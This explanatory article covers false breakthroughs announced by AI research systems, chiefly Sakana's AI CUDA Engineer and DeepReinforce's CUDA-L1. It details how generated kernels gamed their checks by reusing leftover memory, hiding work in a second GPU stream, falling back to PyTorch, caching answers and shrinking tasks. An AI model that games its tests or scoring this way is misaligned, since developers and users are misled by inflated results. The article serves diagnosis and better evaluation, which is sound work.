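# Spurious breakthroughs announced by AI research systems that their own checks missed

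## How AI research systems work and check their own results

An AI research system is software that uses language models to carry out several steps of research with little human help. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write prose and code on request. A research system calls one or more of these models repeatedly to propose an idea, write the code for an experiment, interpret the results, and write the report. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* names several such systems, including Carl from Autoscience Institute, Robin and Kosmos from FutureHouse, and The AI Scientist from the Japanese company Sakana AI.

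AI research systems can produce results faster than people can read them, so developers build in tests, and outsiders mostly see the results that pass. A spurious breakthrough is a result that passes these tests and that the developers announce or write up as an advance, but that later turns out to be false, much smaller than stated, or already known. This has happened several times since 2023.

### Searching for programs and writing papers

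Some research systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, search for a program with a high score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop with two parts. The generator, a language model, writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, ordinary code that the user typically supplies, runs each version and scores it. The generator then alters the higher-scoring versions in the next round. If the goal is a network with as many links as possible and no triangles, the evaluator can count the links and subtract a penalty for each triangle. On 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several.

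Other systems write whole papers. Sakana AI released the first version of The AI Scientist in 2024. Its prompt for generating ideas, printed in *The AI Scientist* (2024), describes the model as "an ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that starts without any human-written code.

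A result in that version begins as a short proposal with a problem, a method and an expected outcome. The system searches academic databases to avoid repeating existing work. A model then writes a plan and Python code, which the system runs. If the code stops with an error, the system marks the attempt as buggy and may later try to repair it. If the code finishes, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and the system also marks the attempt as buggy if a legend is missing or a graph is misleading. Attempts branch into a tree over four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure what it contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model compares the attempts at the tips of the tree and picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage. Another model writes the paper from the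 saved results, and an automated reviewer scores the PDF. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

Humans decide whether to release a system's results. Yamada and colleagues picked three AI-generated manuscripts and submitted them, with the organisers' consent, to a 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as it had arranged beforehand.

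The line between program search and paper writing is blurring. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program-search system whose agents design and run their own experiments on a candidate before sending it to the evaluator.

### One kernel and its score

Many of the clearest cases concern GPU kernels. A GPU, or graphics processor, does thousands of small calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that performs one computation on it, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 tasks in which a language model gets a computation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to produce a faster version. The PyTorch code is both the reference implementation, the trusted version whose output the model's version has to match, and the baseline,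 the program whose running time the model's version has to beat.

In an invented example, the task is to compute the average of 100 million numbers, and the reference kernel takes 200 microseconds. An evaluation harness (the program that runs candidates, tests their output and scores them) gives the reference and each candidate the same five lists of random numbers between 0 and 1. It accepts any candidate whose answers are within 0.01 of the reference's. One candidate passes and takes 160 microseconds, so its speedup is the reference's time divided by its own, 200/160 = 1.25. But if the reference's library has a faster setting that the harness left off, and the reference takes only 128 microseconds with it on, the speedup is 128/160 = 0.8, which means the candidate is slower than what users already had.

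A second candidate returns 0.5 every time without reading the list. The average of 100 million random numbers between 0 and 1 typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.00003, so this candidate passes all five tests. It takes 4 microseconds and scores a speedup of 50.

That is reward hacking, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines as exploiting flaws in the scoring to raise the reward without completing the task. It requires no intention to deceive, because the search keeps whatever scores highest, and a score of 50 beats 1.25. Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, for instance when a rule had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at separate points. A function that must stay positive could then pass the test while dipping below zero between those points.

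The usual remedy is a held-out test, which uses inputs or settings that the system did not have while it searched. In the example, lists of numbers between 0 and 10 would expose the trick, but new lists of numbers between 0 and 1 would not, since 0.5 is right for those too. Legitimate gains also look smaller on held-out tests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that when researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, the programs it found improved test metrics less than expected.

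Selecting the best of many runs makes a spurious result more likely to be reported. *AutoKernel* (2026) runs 50 to 300 experiments per problem, and *CudaForge* (2025) reports the best correct kernel among all its candidates for each task. There is good reason to try many candidates, since Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of the middle-difficulty tasks with one attempt and on 37% with the best of 100. But suppose that one candidate in 500 passes the correctness test through a flaw and shows a speedup so large that it is selected over every valid candidate. If candidates are independent, the chance that at least one such candidate appears among 300 is 1 − (499/500)^300, or about 45%.

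### The built-in checks, in order

The first check is a correctness test, which in KernelBench compares the candidate's output with the reference's on five random inputs and so gives no information about other inputs. The test also depends on a working harness. In February 2025, Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, a kernel-writing system, turned out to have found a memory exploit that let it skip the test in a number of cases (Import AI, 2025). Checking is harder for a paper-writing system because a new experiment usually has no trusted version to compare with. The AI Scientist counts an attempt as free of bugs if the code runs to the end and the plots pass inspection. A model also critiques the code, but code that computes the wrong quantity can still run and produce tidy plots.

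The system then scores the result, and for kernels the score is a running time. *AutoKernel* times a kernel only after testing that its outputs match the reference, contain no invalid numbers and stay the same over three runs. Repeating the timing reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct an error that recurs every time, such as stopping the clock before the GPU has finished.

Claims of progress then come from comparing this time with a baseline, and the result can depend heavily on which baseline is used. Ouyang and colleagues timed kernels by DeepSeek-R1 against two ways of running the same PyTorch code. On the simplest tasks, the kernels beat PyTorch's default mode 12% of the time and its compiled mode 38% of the time. The compiled mode was easier to beat because its fixed overhead slows small computations. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) switched on a faster number format in the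 baseline and added hidden tests, which together cut GPT-5.5's overall speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. A harness can't detect that a better baseline exists, so somebody has to supply it.

Once a system has written a paper, a further check can compare the text with the code and logs. Meng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe such a check in *ScientistOne*. Each citation must refer to a real publication that supports what the paper attributes to it, each number must trace back to a recorded output, each method description must match the code, and each conclusion must follow from the numbers and methods it relies on. Their system tests every claim in a draft this way, but earlier systems mostly had no such step, and their audit found papers from The AI Scientist that reported a score produced by different code from the code submitted. Reading the paper closely is a poor substitute because each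 stage takes its input from the one before, so an early mistake can reappear in every section without causing any inconsistency. A paper that accurately describes a badly designed experiment will still pass the check.

The literature search is meant to catch results that are already known. The AI Scientist runs it mainly on the proposal, before there are any results. In the version that extends human-written code, a filter runs up to ten rounds of queries and discards ideas too similar in meaning to existing papers. A second search during the write-up, of up to 20 rounds, gathers citations and related work. These searches can miss an older result if it is described in another field's vocabulary or missing from the database.

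The automated reviewer then grades the paper. The one that Yamada and colleagues built reads only the PDF, without the code or logs, writes five reviews under the guidelines of a major conference and merges them into a verdict. Its overall agreement with real conference decisions is about as good as the agreement between two human committees, but it errs more towards acceptance. It accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and 52% among papers from 2025, which could not have been in its model's training data. The figure for human committees was 17%, though on a different set of papers. A coin flip would also accept about half of the rejected papers. The reviewer's accuracy comes from seldom rejecting papers that the conference accepted, so its approval is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

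Humans do the final check, and its value depends on what they examine. Yamada and colleagues selected their three manuscripts for fit with the workshop's topic, code that correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, and formatting. Georgiev and colleagues checked some of their constructions of Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, more thoroughly. In three dimensions, a second AI system derived a formula for the size of a set, and the researchers compared the formula with computed sizes. In one instance, a third system translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the third system and there was no exact formula to compare with, so the researchers had to check the proof by hand. People who see only a finished paper have much less evidence to judge it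 by, and Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in Undark that journals and conferences also audit the logs and code.

### What counts as a spurious breakthrough

A result qualifies only if someone presented it as an advance, it had passed the built-in checks, and later scrutiny overturned or greatly reduced it.

Failures that a system's checks catch do not count as spurious breakthroughs. Ouyang and colleagues count a kernel as a failure if it does not compile or run, or if it runs but returns wrong values. The harness catches both kinds, at least on the inputs it tries, and nobody announces them. A system's premature claim of success is also an ordinary bug if the developers catch it before release. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) lists such claims among six recurring failures from four attempts at machine-learning papers.

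An inflated result counts as a spurious breakthrough only if it was announced as an achievement. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 for its own system on KernelBench, and 1.49 after excluding the tasks with known loopholes. The paper presents the two figures together as evidence against the benchmark, so the inflated 3.13 does not qualify.

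Spurious breakthroughs also differ from deliberate human fraud, in which a person invents data and works to get a result they know is false past the checks. The developers of a system that produces a spurious breakthrough believe the result, often because it passed their own checks. "Greatly reduced" has no exact threshold, so some cases will be a matter of judgement.

### The cases nobody found

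The known cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many false results passed the checks and remain undetected, or how many results these systems have released in total. The known cases are probably not a representative sample either, since anyone with the right GPU can rerun a published kernel in minutes, while outsiders may never check a claim that has no public code.

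Tests under fixed conditions can measure how often a model exploits its scoring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which one DeepSeek model did so in 0.6% of cases and a related model with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The paper warns that such rates are specific to the task and set-up that produced them.

Even a careful audit can miss violations. Meng and colleagues examined 75 papers from five systems and had language models vote on whether each program broke the rules of its task. The judges flagged one program that raised its score by rearranging the values within each row of a table, which scrambled the columns. A program from another system, DeepScientist, did the same thing, but only two of five judges objected, short of a majority. The published count for DeepScientist is therefore zero violations in 15 papers, although a footnote describes the one the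 vote missed.

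## How the AI CUDA Engineer's correctness test passed incorrect kernels

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a research system that translates PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then searches for faster versions. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations, and up to five times as fast as CUDA kernels already in use. Two days later Sakana apologised, after outside readers had found that one of the system's fastest kernels passed the correctness test without computing the whole answer.

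### The four stages and the claims

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe a system with four stages. PyTorch code usually bundles a computation with its stored parameters, such as neural network weights, so a language model first rewrites the code as a plain function that receives everything it needs as input. Second, a model translates this function into a CUDA kernel. The evaluation harness compiles the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If the kernel fails, another model call summarises the error and the translating model tries again, up to ten times. Lange and colleagues obtained a working kernel for 229 of the 250 KernelBench tasks.

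The third stage tries to make the kernel faster. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) together write four new versions in each of ten rounds, giving 40 candidates per task. The prompt for each round contains up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, sorted from slowest to fastest, so that the models can work out what made the later ones faster. Sometimes the system prompts the models to combine several good kernels. In the last stage, the system stores its kernels in an archive and retrieves those written for similar tasks as examples for a new one. The whole process costs about $15 per kernel in model fees and takes less than two hours.

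Everything after the translation depends on the correctness test. If an incorrect kernel passes with an enormous speedup, the system includes it in the next prompt as the best example so far and can reuse it from the archive for related tasks. Lange and colleagues give no figures on whether this happened.

The paper's main result is that the system "successfully optimizes" 186 of the 250 tasks, meaning that its kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The median speedup was 1.52 on those 186 tasks and 1.34 over all 250, far below the speedups of 10 to 100 that Sakana had announced for common PyTorch operations. On 149 tasks, the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch's compiled mode. On their project page, Lange and colleagues highlight speedups of 381 for instance normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each channel of an image to a common range, and 147 for multiplying two lower-triangular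 matrices, which are square tables with only zeros above the diagonal.

Sakana also released the archive as a dataset of verified kernels. It contains 30,615 kernels, of which Lange and colleagues count 17,481, or 57%, as correct. For the hardest tasks, which are whole neural networks, their table lists 3,271 correct and 2,249 incorrect kernels, but the errors it lists sum to 3,271. If those two counts are swapped, the archive has 16,459 correct kernels.

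The same table lists 4,084 failures due to inaccurate output, meaning the kernel ran but returned the wrong numbers. So the correctness test did catch thousands of wrong kernels, and Sakana's developers would have seen it working every day.

### How an unfinished answer can pass

A kernel needs a block of GPU memory for its output. Allocating new GPU memory is slow, so PyTorch keeps the blocks that earlier computations have released and reuses them, with the old contents still in them. Programmers can request a block filled with zeros instead, but writing the zeros takes time, and a correct kernel overwrites every number in the block anyway. They therefore routinely request an uncleared block with PyTorch's torch.empty function.

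In an invented example, a candidate kernel should double the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 to get 6, 2, 8 and 4. Because of a bug, it computes only the first result.

1. The harness runs PyTorch, which writes 6, 2, 8, 4 into a block of memory.
2. The harness copies these numbers elsewhere for the comparison and releases the block, which still contains 6, 2, 8, 4.
3. The candidate requests space for four numbers, and PyTorch hands it the same block.
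4. The candidate writes 6 in the first position and stops.
5. The harness reads the block, finds 6, 2, 8, 4, and compares it with the copy. The numbers match, so the candidate passes after doing a quarter of the work.

A candidate that wrote nothing at all would also pass, and it would be faster still. (The harness doesn't have to release PyTorch's final answer for this to happen. PyTorch may also have released a temporary block that contained the same numbers.)

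Now suppose the harness runs the candidate first. The block contains numbers left over from an unrelated computation, say 9, 7, 5, 1. The candidate writes its 6, which gives 6, 7, 5, 1. PyTorch then computes 6, 2, 8, 4. Three of the four numbers differ, so the candidate fails. A correct kernel passes in either order, so a kernel that passes only when PyTorch runs first must be getting part of its answer from PyTorch.

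The usual ways of making a correctness test stricter don't help here. Testing on more random inputs or on held-out inputs fails because PyTorch runs again on each new input and leaves the right answer behind. A tighter tolerance fails because the leftover numbers are PyTorch's own, so they match the copy exactly. That exact match could have been a warning sign, because a kernel that adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch usually gets slightly different last digits.

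Comparing a candidate kernel with a reference is only informative if the candidate can't read the reference's answer. Running the candidate first mostly ensures this, but if the harness repeats the test, the candidate may receive the memory block where PyTorch left its answer from the previous round. An incorrect candidate can then still pass if the harness reuses the same input or if the answer barely depends on the input. Filling the block with invalid values just before the candidate starts would prevent this too.

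### How outsiders found the fault

An X user called main_horse found that one of Sakana's published kernels passed when PyTorch ran first but failed when the kernel ran first. Sakana had listed this kernel's speedup as about 150, but main_horse reported that it ran about 3 times slower than PyTorch, which would make the listed figure about 450 times too high.

The kernel was probably the one for lower-triangular matrices, given the 147 on the project page. A 147-fold speedup looks wrong for that task. Ordinary multiplication of two N×N matrices takes N³ multiplications of single numbers. If both matrices are lower-triangular, most of these involve a zero, and a kernel that skips them needs only about N³/6, which saves a factor of 6 at most. To reach 147, the kernel would also have to do the remaining multiplications more than 24 times as fast as PyTorch does. PyTorch uses heavily tuned libraries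 for this operation, and Lange and colleagues write that their system had trouble improving on matrix multiplication for that reason. A less precise number format could make up some of the difference, but they found that the models struggled to use the GPU's specialised multiplication units.

Lucas Beyer, a machine-learning researcher then at OpenAI, argued that a different warning sign should have been enough to make the developers stop and think. Sakana's code ran the benchmark twice and got very different results. Two timings of the same program on the same GPU normally agree to within a few per cent, so a large disagreement means that at least one is wrong.

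METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had also described this fault publicly before the announcement, when it published its own kernel-writing results on 14 February. Its agent made up to 300 attempts at each task in a filtered version of KernelBench. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) explains that the researchers inspected the solutions by hand and removed one because it was "way too fast". They believed that torch.empty had given the kernel the memory that the reference solution had just used, so the kernel got the answer without computing it.

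METR's results would also have been a useful comparison for Sakana's. After METR removed flawed tasks and suspicious solutions, the average speedup was 2.01, taking the best kernel from any model for each task, and the highest was 30. METR had dropped 45 tasks and added 14 harder ones, so a different set could have had a higher maximum. But Sakana's speedups of 147 and 381 were far above what a similar search had found on mostly the same tasks.

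### What Sakana corrected

Sakana posted its correction on 22 February, and the full text is in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), a page of collected links and reactions. The company thanked main_horse and wrote that its system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". It added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and that it had changed the harness to eliminate "many of such loopholes".

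The revised paper makes the problem sound smaller. Lange and colleagues write that the exploit worked "in a small percentage of cases" and that they have made the harness more robust "to eliminate such loopholes", omitting the qualifier "many of". Neither text gives a count or makes clear whether a "case" is a kernel or a task.

The archive contains about 70 passing kernels per task. If 1% of these passed because of leftover memory, and the faulty kernels turned up independently of one another, about half of all tasks would have at least one (1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 0.51). A kernel that skips most of its work will usually be the fastest for its task, so the paper would report its speedup. In practice, faulty kernels would probably cluster in fewer tasks, because the models write new kernels by altering old ones, but a small percentage of kernels could still account for a large share of the most impressive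 results.

The figures for the two showpiece tasks did change. In the revised paper's charts, the figure for instance normalisation fell from 381 to 4.13. The best result for lower-triangular matrices fell from 147 to about 4.4, within the limit of 6 that skipping zeros allows. The system's first working translation for the triangular task scores only 0.36, close to the 0.33 that main_horse measured. However, the project page still listed 381 and 147 in a copy from November 2025, nine months after the apology.

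| Claim | Announced or listed on the project page | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instance normalisation | 381 | 4.13 |
| Lower-triangular matrices | 147 | about 4.4 |
| Median over the 186 successful tasks | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Typical gain | 10 to 100 times | 10% to 100% (Ha's preliminary estimate) |

The median of 1.52 is the same on the project page and in the revised paper, but this isn't evidence that the fault affected few tasks. When the 186 results are ranked, the median lies between the 93rd and the 94th. Lowering the top result from 381 to 4.13 doesn't change it, and lowering the top 50 wouldn't either unless some of them fell into the lower half. Lange and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the median.

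David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, gave a much lower estimate than the announcement. In the interview with Nikkei Asia that Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* summarises, he put the gain, on preliminary results, "closer to the 10% to 100% level". In terms of speedup, that is 1.1 to 2, where the announcement had promised 10 to 100. The new range fits the paper's medians of 1.34 and 1.52. (The headline refers to speeding up training, but the paper covers only the forward computation that a finished model performs, and leaves out the additional steps that training requires.)

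The revised paper still claims speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations. At least one of these is possible without a memory exploit. The task is to multiply each row of a table with N rows and M columns by the matching number from a list of N numbers. The PyTorch reference code builds a square table with the list on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, then multiplies the two tables in full. This takes N²M multiplications, while multiplying each row directly takes only NM. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes a different kernel-writing system, gives a one-line replacement that multiplies the rows directly and reports a speedup of 64 times. The revised Sakana paper reports about 57 times for the same task. Anyone can read that line and confirm that it computes the right answer, but a speedup over such wasteful code is a poor guide to the speedup a user would get on ordinary programs.

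The other surviving figures deserve more suspicion. The highest, a speedup of up to 128, is for a task that rescales the output of a 3D convolution (an operation that slides a small filter over a volume of data) so that its average is zero, and then takes the average. With the benchmark's settings, the right answer is zero for every input, apart from rounding. A kernel can therefore skip the convolution and return the right answer without reusing anything from PyTorch's memory. This is a flaw in the task, and Sakana's later rescoring of KernelBench excluded tasks with known loopholes of this sort. Only four of the roughly 70 tasks highlighted in the revised paper's charts now reach a speedup of 10.

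### The same fault in KernelBench's harness

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University and the company Cognition AI, encountered the memory fault while training a model to write kernels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their paper, *Kevin*, reports that KernelBench's harness ran the reference immediately before the tested kernel, which then reused the reference's output memory, so a kernel that correctly computed only part of the output would pass. They fixed this by running the tested kernel first, the order that had exposed Sakana's kernel.

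This is good evidence about the mechanism, and it suggests that the fault was already in the benchmark. Simon Guo, one of the paper's authors, is also an author of KernelBench, so the team knew the harness well. But Baronio and colleagues did not rerun Sakana's kernels or report how many of their own had passed by reusing memory, so their account can't show how many of Sakana's results were wrong. Sakana wrote only that the exploit was in "the evaluation code", without specifying whether its developers had written that part or taken it from KernelBench.

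The fault would have done more damage in training than in a single search. Baronio and colleagues give a correct kernel a score of 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one a score of zero. In the simpler version of their training, the model writes 16 kernels for a task, and each kernel is weighted by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. Suppose 15 valid kernels each have a speedup of 1.2 and score 1.5, while one faulty kernel passes the correctness test with a speedup of 150 and scores 150.3. The faulty kernel is nearly 4 standard deviations above the average and the valid ones are about a quarter of a standard deviation below it, so training would push the model strongly towards the faulty kernel and slightly away from the valid ones.

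With the order reversed and several other loopholes closed, the trained model's average speedup was 1.10, compared with 0.53 for the model it started from. The averages use the best of 16 series of attempts at each task and count a task as zero if no kernel was correct. They aren't comparable with Sakana's medians, but they also suggest that real gains on this benchmark were modest in 2025.

### Did the model cheat?

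Sakana said its system had found a way to "cheat", and Ha used the same word. Another interpretation is that people wrote a faulty test and an ordinary search process found the fault.

The first reading, taken in its ordinary sense, requires that a model deliberately wrote an incomplete kernel, expecting the memory to contain the answer. The model would have had to know that the harness ran PyTorch first and released a block of memory of the right size. The prompts that Lange and colleagues describe contain earlier kernels, their speedups, general optimisation advice and profiling data, which measure how a kernel uses the GPU. Their description doesn't mention the harness's code. A record of a model reasoning about leftover memory would be strong evidence of intent, but neither Sakana's post nor the paper's passage on the exploit cites one.

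Some of the kernels that Baronio and colleagues collected look more like deliberate cheating. In one, the model wrote a CUDA kernel but wrapped it in code that switched to PyTorch's own version if the kernel failed. In another, the supposedly new program inherited the reference program's method. These shortcuts are visible in the code, so the team could block them by giving a score of zero to any program that contained certain words. An incomplete kernel that reuses memory has no such line to detect, and it was most likely just a bug.

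Selection explains the rest, as it does for reward hacking in general. Kernels with such a bug pass the test because PyTorch's answer is still in memory, and they rise to the top of the ranking because they do less work. The next prompt then takes its examples from that ranking. The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, though it doesn't settle how much the developers should have noticed.

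Japanese commentators disagreed about this at the time, in posts collected on Scrapbox. Kyo Takano argued that the developers had used matching outputs as a stand-in for equivalent computations, and that the previous result had passed the test because of unexpected CUDA behaviour. He considered this an unintended flaw that could be detected only afterwards. Shane Gu was much harsher. He said Sakana had announced its result with great fanfare without running even intuitive tests, and he doubted that a company that couldn't do basic evaluation would build good products.

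Takano is right that the mistake was easy to make. Three teams working with KernelBench ran into it within a few months. His claim that it was detectable only afterwards is harder to accept, since METR caught its own example before publishing by looking at a result that was too fast. Sakana's developers could have doubted a 147-fold speedup on an operation that PyTorch already did well without knowing anything about memory reuse. They only had to treat it as a probable bug until they could explain it. Halfacree reports that Sakana had thrown out some early results after discovering that the system reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. If that happened before the announcement, the oversight would look worse, because the developers knew about this type of exploit and missed further examples of it. But Halfacree's article doesn't date the discovery, and it may refer to what main_horse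 found.

In the revised paper, Lange and colleagues write that they "sanity-check" their top kernels by hand for accuracy over a range of inputs and for the absence of exploitative code. They don't specify whether they did this before the announcement or only for the revision. If they did it before, the mechanism explains why it failed. A wider range of inputs can't expose the fault while PyTorch still runs first, though running the two programs in the opposite order would have taken only a few minutes. Reading the code is also unreliable, because the request for uncleared memory looks suspicious but is standard. A kernel that METR printed as an example of its agent's good work makes the same request, and then fills in every number. To find the fault by reading, a person would have had to work out for each kernel whether its threads, which a GPU runs in parallel, covered the entire output.

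## False speedups from faulty timing, slow baselines and narrow test inputs

A better correctness test rejects a kernel that returns PyTorch's leftover answer, but a kernel can return the right answer and still get a false speedup. The measured speedup is too high if the timer misses part of the kernel's work or if the baseline is needlessly slow, and it is misleading if the task leaves the kernel almost nothing to compute. KernelBench had all three problems, and the timing problem probably explains most of a published average speedup of 17.7x that later fell to 3.12x.

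### Work that escapes the clock

The CPU gives work to a GPU by adding kernels to a queue, which CUDA calls a stream, and carries on without waiting for the results. The GPU runs the kernels in one stream in order, but it can run kernels from different streams at the same time.

KernelBench's harness measured time with markers in the main stream. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. DeepReinforce, the team behind the kernel-writing system CUDA-L1, shows the code in its blog post on *CUDA-L1*. The harness took four steps:

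1. It added a start marker to the main stream.
2. It ran the candidate.
3. It added an end marker to the main stream.
4. It waited for the GPU to finish.

If the candidate puts its kernel in the main stream, the GPU must finish the kernel before it reaches the end marker, so the measured time is right. But if the candidate creates a second stream and puts the kernel there, the main stream has no work between the two markers. The GPU then reaches the end marker almost immediately, while the kernel is still running.

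Suppose the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate's kernel also takes 2 milliseconds, but runs in a second stream. The main processor takes 0.1 milliseconds to set up that stream, so the timing markers are 0.1 milliseconds apart. The harness reports a speedup of 2/0.1 = 20, although the true speedup is 1. The kernel still passes the correctness test because it does all its work and finishes before the harness reads the answer.

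The fix is to make the main stream wait for all the others before the GPU reaches the end marker. Banning extra streams would be too strict, since programmers use them to run independent operations in parallel. *CUDA-L1* lists stream management among the ten most common techniques in its kernels, so someone reading the code would have had no reason to suspect a second stream.

### Why CUDA-L1's average fell from 17.7 to 3.12

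DeepReinforce built CUDA-L1 by training DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to write faster kernels. In the last stage of training, each prompt contains two earlier kernels with their speedups, and the model must compare them and write a better one. The model's reward is the new kernel's measured speedup. The kernel and its score also go into the pool of examples for later prompts, so a false speedup affects both the model's parameters and those prompts.

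An early version of the paper reports an average speedup of 17.7 over KernelBench's 250 tasks. The revised version reports 3.12.

| | Early results | Revised results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Top quarter starts at | 7.08 | 2.25 |
| Highest | 449 | 120 |
| Tasks with a speedup | 242 of 250 | 240 of 250 |
| Average on an H100 GPU | 17.8 | 2.39 |
| Highest on an H100 GPU | 1,001 | 81.9 |

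All rows except the last two are for the A100, the GPU that DeepReinforce used in training.

The revised paper says that 82 of the 250 kernels used the stream exploit, and it calls the resulting speedup of 18 "entirely artificial". That figure is almost certainly the old headline average of 17.7, rounded. "Entirely" is too strong, because the median fell only from 1.81 to 1.42 and nearly as many kernels still beat PyTorch. The false gains were concentrated in a minority of kernels with very large scores. If the timing error explains the average's whole drop from 17.7 to 3.12, it added 250 × (17.7 − 3.12) = 3,645 to the sum of the speedups, or about 44 for each of the 82 kernels. That is plausible because the highest speedup was 449, though DeepReinforce may also have changed some kernels between the versions.

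The team had been unusually careful about timing. During training, each candidate had a GPU to itself for 30 minutes, enough for tens of thousands to a million rounds. The harness ran the candidate and the reference in random order, divided the measurements into seven groups, and discarded the result if the groups disagreed. Any speedup above 3 triggered a second measurement on another GPU of the same type, and the two had to agree within 10%. The team also compared outputs on 1,000 random inputs, while KernelBench used five.

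These precautions protect against random variation and wrong answers, but the timer misses a kernel in a second stream in every round and on every GPU, so the second measurement would have confirmed the false speedup. Early results on five other GPU models, with averages from 13.9 to 19.0, also seemed to support it independently. These measurements all agreed, whereas Sakana's two benchmark runs had at least disagreed with each other.

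In the early results, the average speedup was 12.3x for single operations, 6.39x for short sequences and 50.8x for whole neural networks. The timing error is a simpler explanation for the last figure than the paper's, which was that CUDA-L1 was especially effective on complex computations. If the clock measures only the time to set up the candidate's work, the candidate's recorded time stays short however much work there is, while the reference's time grows with the task, so long tasks get the largest false speedups. The 50 whole networks made up a fifth of the tasks but contributed about 57% of the summed speedups behind the 17.7x average.

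An outside reader prompted at least part of the correction. On the *CUDA-L1* paper's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, a commenter wrote that "the methodology definitely raises questions" and asked whether the latest code and paper used proper benchmarking. The team replied that it had updated the code to address those concerns, fixing "the time synchronization issue" and adding comparisons with stronger baselines. It's unclear from the exchange whether this reader was the first to notice the error.

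In its blog post, the team gives outsiders less credit. It says its developers identified three kinds of reward hacking during initial training, including the timing exploit, and that over 30% of generated programs attempted some form of reward hacking. But the discussion published with the 17.7 average lists only two kinds. Some programs made the task smaller, for instance by reducing the number of inputs in a batch, and some stored an answer and returned it when the same input address recurred. DeepReinforce had therefore looked for reward hacking and found two kinds, but its published average still included programs that used a third.

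The revised average is still a poor guide to the typical speedup. Without two tasks, which had speedups of 120 and 64, it would be 2.4. Stronger baselines made little difference to CUDA-L1's average speedup, which was 2.77 over PyTorch's compiled mode and 2.81 over CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with less overhead. These baselines run the reference code's steps more efficiently, but they may still use a wasteful method.

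### Tasks too short to time

Even accurate timing can produce a misleading speedup if the task is very short. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds, however much it computes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, which describes a revision of the benchmark, reports that dozens of the original tasks ran in microseconds on an H100, so launching could take up most of the measured time. The lab credits Tri Dao, who is known for fast GPU code, with spotting the problem.

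One such task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and took 0.013 milliseconds. Suppose launching the kernel took 0.010 milliseconds of that and computing took 0.003. A kernel that computes twice as fast would take 0.0115 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.13. A program that computes no faster but halves the launching time would take 0.008 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.63. That speedup is real at this size, but it has almost nothing to do with the kernel's quality and disappears on larger inputs.

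The lab resized its tasks, aiming for running times of 1 to 15 milliseconds. It enlarged the ReLU task until it took 6.97 milliseconds, so saving 0.005 milliseconds of launch time now gives a speedup of only 1.0007x. Multiplying two square matrices went from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds, and adding up numbers went from 0.0148 to 5.41 milliseconds. The lab also shrank tasks that took more than 15 milliseconds.

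### A wasteful baseline and a constant answer

In September 2025, seven months after the AI CUDA Engineer's correction, Sakana published its rescoring of KernelBench. Lange and colleagues ran a newer system on 200 tasks, each a single operation or a short sequence of operations. Its average speedup was 3.13x, well above the published result for Baronio and colleagues' model, Kevin. The average fell to 1.49x when the Sakana team excluded the tasks it considered compromised.

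The paper lists 88 of the 200 tasks as compromised, which leaves 112. If both averages weight every task equally, the excluded tasks averaged a speedup of (200 × 3.13 − 112 × 1.49)/88, or about 5.2. The paper prints two kernels from these tasks, with speedups of 51 and 124. If the 3.13 average includes both, these two tasks account for 28% of the summed speedup across all 200.

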